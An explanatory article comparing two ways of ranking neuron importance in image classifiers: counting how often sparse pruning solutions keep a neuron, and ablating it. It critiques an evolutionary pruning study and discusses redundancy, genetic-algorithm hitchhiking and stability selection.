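# Neuron importance in trained networks: recurrence across sparse solutions compared with ablation

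## Neurons, masks and two ways of calling a neuron important

Neuron importance is the extent to which a single unit in a trained neural network matters for the network's output. Researchers can rank neurons by importance in two ways. They can search for small subnetworks that still perform well and count how often each neuron appears in them, or they can take one network, switch a neuron off and measure what changes. These methods measure different things, so a neuron can rank at the top of one list and at the bottom of the other.

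### From a picture to a class score

Most of the networks discussed here are image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. An image classifier has two parts. The *feature extractor* is large, has usually already been trained on a huge collection of general photographs, and turns the picture into a list of numbers. The *head* is much smaller and uses that list to choose a class. ResNet-50, a widely used extractor, outputs 2,048 numbers for each picture. In *Multiobjective Evolutionary Pruning of Deep Neural Networks with Transfer Learning*, Poyatos, Molina and colleagues (2023) froze a ResNet-50 and trained only a head, with a hidden layer of 512 units and one output per class. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used a simpler head, a linear classifier on the same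 2,048 numbers.

A *neuron* here is the source of any one of those numbers. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word similarly, for the output of one dimension of any network component. Other authors write "unit" or "feature". In the convolutional layers of an image network, a neuron is a filter that gives a value at every position in the picture, and ResNet-50 averages those values at its last step. Many neurons end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so their outputs are zero or higher.

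The head weighs these outputs and adds them up. In the linear case, the score for class $c$ is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ on the picture, $w_{cj}$ is the weight that connects neuron $j$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The score $z_c$ is the *logit* of class $c$, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. (A further step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities without altering their order.) Logits are worth watching because they can move a long way before the prediction does. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, rely on this when they remove a visual cue from a picture: they record the fall in the predicted class's logit, since a cue may weigh heavily in a decision without being enough to change the label.

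### Masks and the Pareto front

A *mask* is a list of zeros and ones, one entry $m_j$ for each neuron of a layer. Put into the formula above, it gives

$$z_c(m) = b_c + \sum_j m_j\, w_{cj}\, a_j$$

so a zero deletes that neuron's term for every class and every picture. A layer of 2,048 neurons has $2^{2048}$ possible masks, a number with more than 600 digits, and nobody can try them all. Researchers therefore use search methods that build new masks out of the better ones found so far. In the work of Poyatos and colleagues the head also goes through training again for each new mask, so the weights $w_{cj}$ differ from one candidate to the next.

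A *sparse solution* is a mask that keeps few neurons and still gives good performance. These two objectives conflict, so the search returns a set of masks rather than a single best one. One mask *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of masks that no other mask dominates. Any mask that improves on one of these in one objective is worse in another.

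Three results that Poyatos and colleagues report for a set of eye-disease pictures with four classes show the idea:

| Network | Share of the layer's weights left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsest solution | 0.09% | 0.504 |
| Middle solution | 3.3% | 0.694 |
| No pruning | 100% | 0.732 |

Deleting a neuron deletes all its connections to the head, so 0.09% corresponds to about two neurons out of 2,048 and 3.3% to about 68. Each step down the table buys accuracy and pays for it in size, and none of the three dominates another. Now add a fourth network, which the same team produced with an older method that simply deletes the smallest weights. At 3.3% it reached an accuracy of only 0.380. The middle solution dominates it, being far more accurate at the same size, and so does the sparsest solution, which is both smaller and more accurate. The fourth network is off the front. The unpruned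 network could drop off as well if a search turned up a smaller one that matched its accuracy. (The actual search had a third objective, the ability to recognise pictures unlike the training data.)

With only 68 neurons, accuracy is within four percentage points of what all 2,048 achieve. Most of the other neurons may be useless for telling eye diseases apart, or many of them may carry the same information as the 68 and be able to replace them. The accuracy of one small network isn't enough to determine which is true.

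### Kept and firing

Pruning researchers awkwardly call neurons "active" in two senses. Poyatos and colleagues call a neuron active if its entry in the mask is one, and their search minimises the number of active neurons, among other things. They also use "activations" to mean the values that neurons output on a particular picture, which change from picture to picture while the mask stays the same.

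A neuron is *kept* if the mask retains it, and *firing* on a picture if its output on that picture is above zero. It contributes to a logit only if it is both kept and firing, because the formula multiplies $m_j$ by $a_j$.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and found that unit 150 in its last convolutional layer responds to airplanes. A simple threshold on the unit's peak output separates airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. A mask that retains unit 150 retains it for every picture, including kitchens, where the unit may output almost nothing. In the extreme case, a neuron's output is zero, and Sajjad and colleagues call such a neuron dead. If a neuron is dead on every picture, a mask can keep it without affecting any logit, so its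 presence in a sparse solution is due to chance in the search.

### Counting across solutions, removing from one network

The *recurrence frequency* of a neuron is the share of a stated collection of sparse solutions in which it is kept. For $K$ solutions with masks $m^{(1)}, \dots, m^{(K)}$,

$$r_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_j^{(k)}$$

A neuron's frequency depends on the collection of masks over which it is counted, so the collection has to be stated. The same neuron can have one frequency over a Pareto front and another over only the smallest masks. Poyatos and colleagues ranked each neuron by how often the solutions on their Pareto front kept it.

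*Ablation* works on a single trained network. The researcher replaces a neuron's output with zero, with its average or with a value from another input (the choice matters), and measures the change in the network's output. If only one neuron goes and all the others stay intact, the change is that neuron's *single-ablation effect*. Measured on the logit of class $c$, it is

$$E_j = z_c(\text{intact}) - z_c(a_j \text{ replaced})$$

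Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that silencing a single cell in a living brain is technically difficult. In an artificial network, however, a researcher can silence any neuron and record how all the others respond. Bau and colleagues silenced units by forcing their output to zero, without changing the rest of the network or retraining it. They ranked 512 units by the damage from silencing each one alone, then silenced the four most important for "ski resort" together. These four units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

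A recurrence frequency describes a population of small networks selected for performing well, each of which may have its own newly trained head, whereas an ablation effect describes a single network as it stands. A neuron might therefore be very easy for a new head to use and still have almost no effect on the deployed network's output.

### Two neurons, either of which will do

The disagreement does not depend on retraining. It appears in a network small enough to write out in full. Take two neurons, A and B, which both output 1 on a certain picture. Suppose the head computes the logit of the correct class as $3 \times \max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two outputs, and a rival class has a fixed logit of 2. (A head with a hidden layer can do this, since $\max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$.) There are four masks:

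| Neurons kept | Logit of correct class | Logit of rival | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 | correct |
| A only | 3 | 2 | correct |
| B only | 3 | 2 | correct |
| neither | 0 | 2 | wrong |

A *sufficient set* is a set of neurons that preserves the prediction when all others are removed. Three of the four masks qualify. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any member makes it insufficient. Only A alone and B alone are minimal, so each neuron has a recurrence frequency of one half across the minimal solutions. Ablating either neuron alone in the intact network leaves the logit at 3, so both single-ablation effects are exactly zero, although removing the pair destroys the prediction. This is an example of *redundancy*, in which two or more neurons can replace each other, so losing one alone changes little. Neither A nor B is a *necessary neuron*, which is one whose removal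 from the otherwise intact network destroys the prediction.

A third neuron, C, that has no connection to the head appears in no minimal solution, and its ablation effect is zero, like those of A and B. Single ablation therefore gives A, B and C the same score, while the recurrence count separates the two useful neurons from the useless one. Recurrence is arguably more informative here, which is a reason not to treat ablation as the gold standard by default.

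Whether ablation shows zero effect also depends on which output is measured. If the head computed $3a + 3b$, ablating A would cut the logit from 6 to 3 without changing the predicted class. A researcher who looked only at predictions would report no effect, despite the large change in the logit.

Trained networks also contain this kind of redundancy, but in a messier form. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and removed units from its first hidden layer, singly and in pairs. When they removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it still got right after losing either unit alone. But removing unit 12 by itself lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. The two units are redundant with each other on certain sixes but far from interchangeable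 on other digits.

Philosophers call the general situation overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that it predictably biases research on neural networks toward missing causes. Most causal methods test whether the output would have differed without a given component. When several components are each enough to produce the output, removing any one of them leaves it unchanged, so these methods miss them all.

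Either of two interventions can also be enough to *change* an answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked groups of 12 neurons in small language models and overwrote their outputs with values from a related question, which usually flipped the model's answer. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. Among the cases where the full group flipped the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Yavuz identified these pairs from the logits and did not confirm them by having the models write out answers. Still, anyone who reported one such subset as *the* neurons behind the answer would be choosing among several.

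### Correlation and intervention

Evidence that a neuron matters can come from correlation or from intervention. Correlational evidence comes from observing, for example, that a neuron fires on pictures with trees and that the network tends to call those pictures forests. An intervention changes the neuron and checks whether the output changes too. Bau and colleagues frame their work around this distinction, asking whether a unit that responds to trees plays a causal role or is a spurious correlation. The two kinds of evidence can disagree. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in five language models both by ablation and by how informative a neuron's output is about the type of prompt, and the rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one model. Recurrence has elements of both. The search removes neurons, but many at once, and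 the count afterwards records only that a neuron's presence went along with good performance among the survivors. Because no step isolates a single neuron, its recurrence frequency is closer to correlational evidence.

The difference affects what someone can claim when explaining a prediction. "The network called this a ski resort because of the snow unit" is a causal claim about one network and one picture. A count over other networks can suggest which units to examine, but it can't show that the snow unit caused this prediction.

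Errors in an importance ranking matter more in *repair*, because somebody acts on the ranking. A standard test uses photographs of water birds and land birds in which the background usually matches the bird, so a classifier learns to rely on the background. Darbinyan and colleagues scored the 2,048 ResNet-50 neurons by whether they depend more on the bird or on its surroundings, and trained a classifier on the best 100. Accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background rose from 60.2% to 67.7%. The same method made results worse with another extractor, DINOv2, probably because its neurons separate bird from background less cleanly. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, instead look for neurons with higher typical outputs on a class's misclassified pictures than on its correctly classified ones, set them to zero and retrain the last layer. Deleting neurons may be unnecessary,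 since Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, matched the best existing methods by retraining the last layer on a small set of pictures without the misleading correlation. If A and B from the example were both background detectors, ablating them one at a time would have made both look unimportant, and zeroing A alone would not have repaired the classifier.

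An *audit* asks whether a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. In an experiment in *ICON decomposition* (2026), a network trained on doctored pictures of skin lesions learned to treat a microscope artifact as a sign of melanoma. The test pictures also included timestamps, which were absent from the training data, so the network could not have learned to rely on them. The correlation between timestamp and artifact ranged from 0.32 to 0.95, and an auditor going by correlation would have grown more suspicious of the timestamps as it increased.

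## A study that ranked neurons by how often sparse solutions keep them

Poyatos and colleagues searched for sparse solutions on six image datasets, counted how often each neuron appeared in them, and used ten frequently kept neurons per dataset to explain how the network distinguishes classes. Their method, MO-EvoPruneDeepTL, is good at finding small networks that work. There is much less evidence for their explanation, because they never switched off any of those neurons to see whether the classifications changed.

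The method extends an earlier one from the same group, *EvoPruneDeepTL* (Poyatos, Molina and colleagues, 2022), which evolved masks for accuracy and used size only to break ties. Some experiments pruned the hidden layers of the head, and others pruned the 2,048 outputs of ResNet-50. Pruning the ResNet-50 outputs gave the best accuracy on four of the six datasets. Those masks kept between 45% and 68% of the neurons on average, since the search put little pressure on size. In 2023 the team made size a separate objective, and the median mask on each front then kept only 3% to 16%.

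### How the search scores a mask

To score a mask, the program trains a new head on the neurons the mask keeps. It makes up to 600 passes through the training pictures and stops early if ten passes in a row bring no improvement. It then records the accuracy on the test pictures, the number of neurons kept, and how well the pruned network recognises pictures from outside its task.

For the last of these objectives Poyatos and colleagues used a method called ODIN, which divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The largest resulting value is the picture's score:

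$$f(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

The team set $T$ to 1,000. Familiar pictures tend to score higher, because one class stands out more clearly, and the network treats any picture that scores below a threshold as unfamiliar. The unfamiliar pictures came from the other five datasets, so a network for eye diseases had to reject corals, leaves and hands. The objective is the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar picture scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

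### One generation

The search uses NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. It starts from 30 random masks, scores them, and repeats the following steps.

1. It draws two masks at random and takes the better one as a parent, then does the same again for a second parent.
2. It combines the parents into two children. For each neuron, a coin flip decides which child takes its entry from which parent.
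3. It flips each entry of each child with probability 1/2,048, which changes about one neuron per child.
4. It trains a head for each child and scores it on the three objectives.
5. It puts the children in with the existing masks and keeps the best 30. Masks that no other mask dominates come first, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on. When a group is too large for the remaining places, masks with few close neighbours on the objectives win, which keeps the front spread out.

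If one parent keeps neurons 1, 2, 6 and 8 and the other keeps 1, 4 and 8, both children will keep neurons 1 and 8 unless a mutation intervenes, whether or not those neurons are useful. Coin flips decide which child gets each of neurons 2, 4 and 6. One child might get all three and the other none, but the children's neuron counts still add up to seven, as their parents' did.

Crossover therefore doesn't shrink masks on average, and mutation changes only about one neuron at a time. Masks get smaller mainly because smaller children survive. A run ends after 200 scored masks, which leaves 85 generations if the first 30 masks count towards that total. The smallest solutions on three of the datasets keep about two neurons, and 85 generations is far too few to get there from masks with a thousand. Some of the starting masks were presumably tiny already, although Poyatos and colleagues describe them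 only as random. Masks that descend from the same few ancestors share some neurons because they inherited them, not only because the neurons are useful, so shared ancestry can raise a neuron's recurrence frequency.

The team ran the search ten times on each dataset, which comes to 2,000 scored masks. A run took from five and a half hours on the eye-disease pictures to 28 hours on the artworks. The team then pooled the ten fronts, removed every solution that another dominated, and took the recurrence counts from this merged front.

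### Six small datasets and a doubtful baseline

Most of the datasets are small. The coral set has 76 test pictures for 14 classes, so one picture more or less moves accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. (For corals and citrus leaves, the team rotated the pictures through five different splits into training and test sets.)

| Dataset | Pictures | Classes | Training / test | "No pruning" accuracy, 2023 | Unpruned accuracy, 2022 |
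|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATARACT | eye diseases | 4 | 480 / 121 | 0.732 | 0.703 |
| LEAVES | citrus leaves, healthy and diseased | 4 | 476 / 120 | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| PAINTING | artworks | 5 | 7,721 / 856 | 0.951 | 0.939 |
| PLANTS | leaves of different plants | 27 | 2,340 / 236 | 0.480 | 0.432 |
| RPS | rock, paper, scissors gestures | 3 | 2,520 / 372 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| SRSMAS | corals | 14 | 333 / 76 | 0.885 | 0.832 |

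The last two columns should roughly agree because they describe the same kind of head on the same data, but they don't. All six figures in the 2023 column match, to the third decimal, the accuracies that Poyatos and colleagues reported in 2022 for heads with a pruned hidden layer, so the 2023 baseline is probably a copying error. If so, the eye-disease solution with about 68 neurons, at 0.694, is about one percentage point less accurate than the unpruned network, rather than the four points given earlier.

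### Small networks that work

As a pruning method, the search does well. Poyatos and colleagues took the median-sized and the smallest solution from each front and compared them with two simple rules that cut the network to the same size. One rule removes the smallest weights, and the other removes the neurons with the lowest average connection values. The evolved masks beat both rules in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Three of the median-sized ones give the range:

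| Dataset and share of weights left | Smallest weights removed | Weakest neurons removed | Evolved mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINTING, 15.5% | 0.747 | 0.524 | 0.935 |
| SRSMAS, 8.8% | 0.454 | 0.408 | 0.782 |
| RPS, 5.0% | 0.943 | 0.900 | 0.894 |

At least one simple rule beat the search in both hand-gesture comparisons and, narrowly, in the comparison for the smallest coral network. Elsewhere the search led, often by a very large margin. Some of that lead may come from retraining, since each evolved mask gets its own trained head, whereas the simple rules make their cuts all at once. The search also had an advantage because it chose its masks by their accuracy on the test pictures. That advantage can't account for a 19-point lead on 856 pictures of artworks, so it seems safe to conclude that the search finds combinations of neurons that carry a lot of information about the classes.

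### The neurons that kept coming back

Some neurons appear in a large majority of the solutions on every front. The table lists the frequencies and the mask sizes, which are converted here from shares of weights.

| Dataset | Recurrence frequency of the ten highlighted neurons | Neurons in the median mask | Neurons in the smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATARACT | 60% to over 80% | about 68 | about 2 |
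| LEAVES | two at 100%, two more close to it | about 221 | about 59 |
| PAINTING | at least 70% | about 317 | about 2 |
| PLANTS | 60% to 80% | about 227 | about 5 |
| RPS | over 80% | about 102 | about 5 |
| SRSMAS | at least 60% | about 180 | about 2 |

The median mask for the hand gestures keeps one neuron in twenty, yet each of the ten neurons appears in more than four fifths of the solutions, so the search is clearly biased towards them.

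The sizes also limit what the frequencies can mean. The smallest eye-disease network keeps about two neurons, so it lacks at least eight of the ten. It still classifies half the pictures correctly, while guessing among four equally common classes would give a quarter. On the citrus leaves, it was easier for two neurons to appear in every solution, because even the smallest mask there keeps 59.

Poyatos and colleagues don't report how many solutions each front contains, even in the version published in *Applied Soft Computing* in August 2023. With a population of 30 and ten runs, the maximum is 300. For the hand gestures, another experiment gives a rough estimate. The team grouped the solutions by accuracy, and the group between the 60th and 70th percentiles contained only one model. If one model is a tenth of the front, the whole front probably has about 20 solutions or fewer, and adding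 or dropping a neuron in just one of them would change that neuron's frequency by five percentage points or more. The team also added the unpruned network to each front. If the counts included it, every neuron's count went up by one.

It is also a little unclear how the team picked the ten neurons. The team describes them in one sentence as the most relevant neurons according to Grad-CAM, a method for drawing heat maps, and in another as the neurons that appear in most of the solutions. The bar charts show recurrence frequencies, so the team presumably ranked the neurons by frequency.

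Solutions that share these neurons can still differ a good deal. When Poyatos and colleagues let groups of pruned networks vote on each picture, the vote was usually more accurate than the best network in the group. On the hand gestures, networks that were each about 90% accurate reached almost 96% together. Voting only helps if the networks make different mistakes, so the networks on the front must differ in more than size.

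In a 2022 experiment, Poyatos and colleagues removed the "paper" gesture from the hand pictures, which made the task so easy that even the unpruned network reached 100%. They then compared the best mask from each run with the most similar other mask that the run had scored. On average the two differed in about 20% of their entries, or some 400 neurons, whereas the difference was never more than 4% in the other experiments of this kind. They thought the difference was larger here because many different masks could solve the easy task. If so, a neuron's absence from a good mask is weak evidence that the neuron isn't useful, since others may have been doing the same job.

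### From heat maps to class decisions

To find out what the ten neurons look at, Poyatos and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. The method highlights the regions of a picture that a class score depends on. It starts from the convolutional layers, where neuron $k$ produces a map $A^k$ with a value at each position $(u,v)$. Grad-CAM asks how quickly the logit of class $c$ would rise if the values in that map rose slightly, and averages the answer over the $Z$ positions:

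$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

It then adds up the maps of all the neurons, each multiplied by its $\alpha$, and replaces negative values with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Stretched over the original picture and coloured in, $L^c$ becomes a heat map, with warm colours where the evidence for the class is strongest.

Ordinary Grad-CAM combines all the neurons into one heat map per class, but the 2023 study shows a separate heat map for each of the ten neurons. The team gives no formula, but the natural way is to keep only one term of the sum, $\alpha_j^c A^j$. Since $\alpha_j^c$ is a single number for the whole picture, it can make the map stronger or weaker, or blank it out if it is negative, but it can't change the map's shape. At the last convolutional layer, where people usually apply Grad-CAM, such a heat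 map shows little more than where neuron $j$ fires. Because ResNet-50 is frozen, $A^j$ is the same in every solution, including the ones that discard the neuron.

The team's descriptions of the heat maps are believable on those terms. In the hand gesture images, the warm areas lie on the fingers and the gaps between them. In a painting of a woman, they cover the face, then the arms and hair. The maps highlight the outline of one coral and the centre and tips of another.

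The team goes beyond describing where neurons fire, writing that the recurring neurons were "key in the whole training and inference process" and that the highlighted pixels were "important to decide the class of each of these images". A neuron that fires on fingers might well help to recognise a gesture, but it might also be redundant if other neurons fire on fingers too.

### What the study did not test

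The counts pool all the classes of a dataset, so a neuron that is indispensable for recognising one of the 27 plant classes could have the same frequency as a neuron that helps a little with all of them. A class-specific claim would need separate measurements for each class. Poyatos and colleagues came closest to this in 2022, when they removed one class at a time from three of the datasets and ran the search again. Accuracy on the eye-disease pictures was 0.871 without the retina class but only 0.761 without the cataract class, so they concluded that cataracts are the easiest class to recognise. They compared accuracies and the number of neurons kept, but not which neurons were kept.

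The counts also pool the three objectives. A solution can reach the front by detecting unfamiliar pictures well or just by being very small, so a neuron may recur because it helps to tell eyes from corals rather than one eye disease from another. The smallest coral network, with an accuracy of 0.145, presumably counts as much as the median one, at 0.782, although we can probably learn little from its neurons about how a working classifier recognises corals.

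In their equations, Poyatos and colleagues define the first objective as accuracy on a validation set, a separate group of pictures for making choices during the search, but their algorithm uses the test set. The search therefore favours neurons that happen to suit the test pictures, and no unused pictures remain to check them on. With 121 eye-disease pictures and 2,000 scored masks, some neurons may be kept often partly by luck.

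The team ran no significance tests, explaining that ten runs were too few and more would have taken too long. Ten runs could still have been informative if the team had kept separate counts for each run. A neuron that reached the front in all ten runs would be a much better candidate than one whose high count came from a single run with many solutions, but merging the fronts hides this difference.

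Neither the preprint nor the journal version reports ablating the neurons, which would have been the most direct test. Poyatos and colleagues announce an "ablation study" as future work, but they use the term in another common sense, to mean removing steps of their algorithm to see which ones help the search converge. Ablating the neurons would have taken little compute by comparison. Each solution already has a trained head, so setting one of the two LEAVES neurons that appear in every solution to zero and reclassifying the 120 test pictures requires no training.

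## How much a high recurrence frequency can show statistically

A neuron that appears in 80% of the sparse solutions looks important when the average solution keeps only one neuron in ten. How surprising this is depends on how many independent searches produced the solutions, which is hard to tell when they come from a genetic algorithm.

A recurrence frequency estimates the probability that the same search, run again on the same pictures with new random numbers, would keep the neuron in a mask on its front. This probability depends on the search as well as the neuron, so changing the budget, starting masks or objectives would change it. A frequency far above the average share of kept neurons suggests that the search favours the neuron for some reason, provided that luck can't explain it.

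### What luck alone produces

Suppose every neuron is useless, and each mask keeps each of the 2,048 neurons with a probability of 10%. The expected number of neurons that reach a recurrence frequency of 60% or more in $K$ independent masks is

$$2048\sum_{i\,\ge\, 0.6K}\binom{K}{i}\,0.1^{\,i}\;0.9^{\,K-i}$$

| Independent masks | Appearances needed | Chance for one neuron | Expected number of neurons |
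|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 in 117 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 in 6,800 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 12 | 1 in 17 million | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 30 | less than 1 in $10^{17}$ | practically 0 |

With 50 independent masks, chance can be ruled out as the explanation for neurons that reach a recurrence frequency of 60%. With five masks, chance produces more than enough such neurons to fill a list of ten, though the number depends on mask size. It is about two if the masks keep 5% of the neurons and about 54 if they keep 15%.

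Adding the unpruned network to the collection, as Poyatos and colleagues did with their fronts, makes it even more likely that a neuron will reach a high recurrence frequency by chance. If one of ten solutions keeps every neuron, a neuron needs only five appearances in the other nine, and the expected number that reach the required frequency by chance rises from 0.3 to 1.8. With one unpruned network among five solutions, the expected number is 107.

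When masks resemble each other, the number of masks overstates the evidence. A standard correction is

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two masks. It gives the number of independent masks that would estimate the frequency equally precisely. Two masks that keep 205 neurons each would share about 20 by chance, and if they share 57, their correlation is 0.2. Fifty masks with that correlation are worth about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of further masks would bring the total above five. The correction is exact for the variance and only a rough guide to rare events, but it shows how quickly 50 solutions can shrink to the top row of the table.

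### Masks with common ancestors

Masks from one run of a genetic algorithm are related by descent. In the search that Poyatos and colleagues used, a run starts with 30 initial masks and produces about 170 children, and mutation flips about one entry per child. Even after an unbroken chain of 85 generations, a mask would have only about 85 mutated entries on average, so more than 95% of its entries would be copied from the initial masks. Real chains are probably much shorter.

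A given neuron's entry flips only about 0.08 times on average in an entire run. If 20 of the final 30 masks keep that neuron, nearly all of them must have inherited it from however many of the starting masks kept it, rather than each gaining it through a separate flip.

The number of founders that include a given neuron depends on the density of the starting masks, which neither the 2022 study nor the 2023 one reports. In 2022, Poyatos and colleagues set each mask entry to one with a fixed probability, but their list of parameters omits its value. If founders keep half the neurons, each neuron starts in about 15 of them. If they keep 10%, each starts in about three. If they keep 1%, roughly three quarters of the neurons are in no founder, and only a rare mutation could add one of them. A neuron may therefore have a low recurrence frequency because it was never tried in most runs.

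Useless neurons can also spread by *hitchhiking*, a term from biology, where Maynard Smith and Haigh introduced the idea in 1974. *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* (2007) explains that a neutral gene variant can spread because it lies on the same chromosome as a favourable mutation, and that the effect is stronger when the two are closer together.

The classic demonstration of hitchhiking in computing uses a family of test problems that Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) designed to suit genetic algorithms in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*. In one version, a string of 64 bits is divided into eight blocks and earns eight points for each block that consists entirely of ones. A genetic algorithm should do well by combining finished blocks from different parents. But in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, the genetic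 algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average. A much simpler method, which flips one random bit and keeps the change unless the score drops, needed 6,179. They attributed at least part of the delay to hitchhiking. Once a string had a finished block, its descendants spread through the population and carried along the zeros it happened to have elsewhere. In a pruning search, the hitchhikers would be useless neurons that happened to share a mask with useful ones.

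That experiment used single-point crossover, which cuts both parents at one place and swaps the ends, so a child usually inherits neighbouring bits together. The pruning search uses uniform crossover, which decides by a separate coin flip which parent each neuron's bit comes from. If only one parent keeps a useless neuron, a child that inherits the useful neurons has an even chance of avoiding it. *On the Workings of Genetic Algorithms* (2009) compared uniform crossover with no crossover and found much less hitchhiking with uniform crossover, although positions with no effect on the score still drifted slowly away from an even split. Hitchhiking is therefore probably less of a problem in the pruning search than in the single-point experiment.

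Recurrence frequency is still vulnerable to hitchhiking, which can occur even between elements that aren't neighbours. *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) describes a form that depends only on ancestry. When an important change spreads, earlier changes in the same line of descent spread with it.

The pruning search has one safeguard against useless neurons. Each one makes a mask larger, so a mask without it dominates if it scores at least as well on the other objectives. But every mask gets a newly trained head, and on the eye-disease pictures one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so a mask with a useless neuron can stay on the front because its head got one more picture right by luck.

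Chance also determines which of two equally good neurons recurs. Mitchell and colleagues point out in their 1992 paper that a genetic algorithm with two equally good solutions samples both at first but eventually settles on one through random fluctuations. With the interchangeable neurons A and B from the earlier example, one run might end with A in every mask and B in none, and another with the reverse. Anyone who saw only the first run would conclude that A is indispensable. The rule that favours masks with few close neighbours doesn't help, because it compares objective values, and masks that differ only in whether they contain A or B have the same values.

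Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, say that hitchhiking causes a loss of independent samples. To keep samples independent, they recommend a large enough population, slow enough selection and enough mutation that no position has the same value in a large majority of the strings. Mitchell and colleagues saw much less hitchhiking in a modified problem with a population of 2,000, slower selection and 24 irrelevant bits between neighbouring blocks. By comparison, the pruning search has 30 masks and very little mutation.

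For the hand-gesture pictures, each of the ten highlighted neurons appears in more than 80% of the solutions on a front that probably contains about 20. If all ten runs contributed to that front, chance is a poor explanation. But two good runs might have supplied every solution that remained after the fronts were merged. In that case, it would be safer to count each run as one observation. With masks that keep 5% of the neurons, about five neurons would appear in both runs by chance.

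### Stability selection

Statisticians have developed a theory for a similar count. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) start with any method that picks a few variables out of many. They run it on a random half of the data, record which variables it picks, and repeat this about 100 times. They keep the variables that it picks in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the runs.

Under certain assumptions, the expected number of useless variables that get through is limited:

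$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

Here $V$ is the number of useless variables among those kept, $p$ is the number of candidates, $q$ is the average number of variables the method picks from one half of the data, and $\pi$ is the threshold, which must be above one half. For 2,048 neurons and a threshold of 0.8, the bound is about 34 if each mask keeps 205 neurons, and about 0.3 if each keeps 20. For the bound to be no more than one, each mask can keep at most 35 neurons.

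The bound of 34 may seem odd next to the table above, where 50 independent masks of the same size made luck practically impossible. The proof explains the difference:

1. In any one half of the data, the method picks a given useless variable with a probability of at most $q/p$, which is 10% here.
2. Two halves with no data in common are independent, so the method picks it in both with a probability of at most 1%.
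3. A variable picked in 80% of the halves goes missing in 20% of them. Split the data in two repeatedly, and at most 40% of the splits have a half in which it is missing. In at least 60% of the splits, the method picks it in both halves.
4. If the average rate of such double picks is at most 1%, the probability that a useless variable reaches a rate of 60% is at most 1/60. Across 2,048 variables that makes about 34.

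The 100 random halves count as only two independent samples of the data because they overlap. A useless variable that happens to match the answers in this set of pictures will tend to match them in most of the halves too, so repeating the search can't correct for the coincidence.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on 115 bacterial samples with measurements for 4,088 genes, looking for genes related to vitamin production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so any shuffled gene the method selected was an error. When tuned for prediction in the usual way, the Lasso, a standard regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, selected 14 shuffled genes. With selection frequencies, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly, and with an extra random element in the Lasso, all six ranked above every shuffled gene. Frequency thresholds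 between 0.6 and 0.9 gave similar results.

An evolutionary search doesn't meet all the conditions of the theorem. The worst problem is that it doesn't resample the data. The pruning study measures every mask's accuracy on the same test pictures, and masks from one run share ancestors, so nothing in the study corresponds to the two independent halves in step 2. The theorem also assumes that the useless variables are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that the method treats them all alike. Neurons in ResNet-50 probably violate this, since the search is more likely to pick a useless neuron whose output closely follows a useful neuron's than a dead one. The remaining assumption, that the method picks useful variables at least as readily as random guessing, probably holds for all but the smallest masks.

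Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011) removed the last two assumptions. As *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes, their version needs neither exchangeability nor a method that beats guessing. It always uses pairs of non-overlapping halves of the data, and the original bound holds even with a single pair. The tradeoff is that the guarantee now limits how many variables that the method rarely picks end up in the final selection. Shah and Samworth argue that a precise definition of "signal" and "noise" variables isn't helpful here.

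If ten neurons carry the same information and a good mask needs any one of them, each may appear in only a tenth of the masks, but it would be wrong to call them noise. A guarantee about how reliably the search picks a neuron would therefore suit neurons rather well, since that reliability is all a recurrence count measures.

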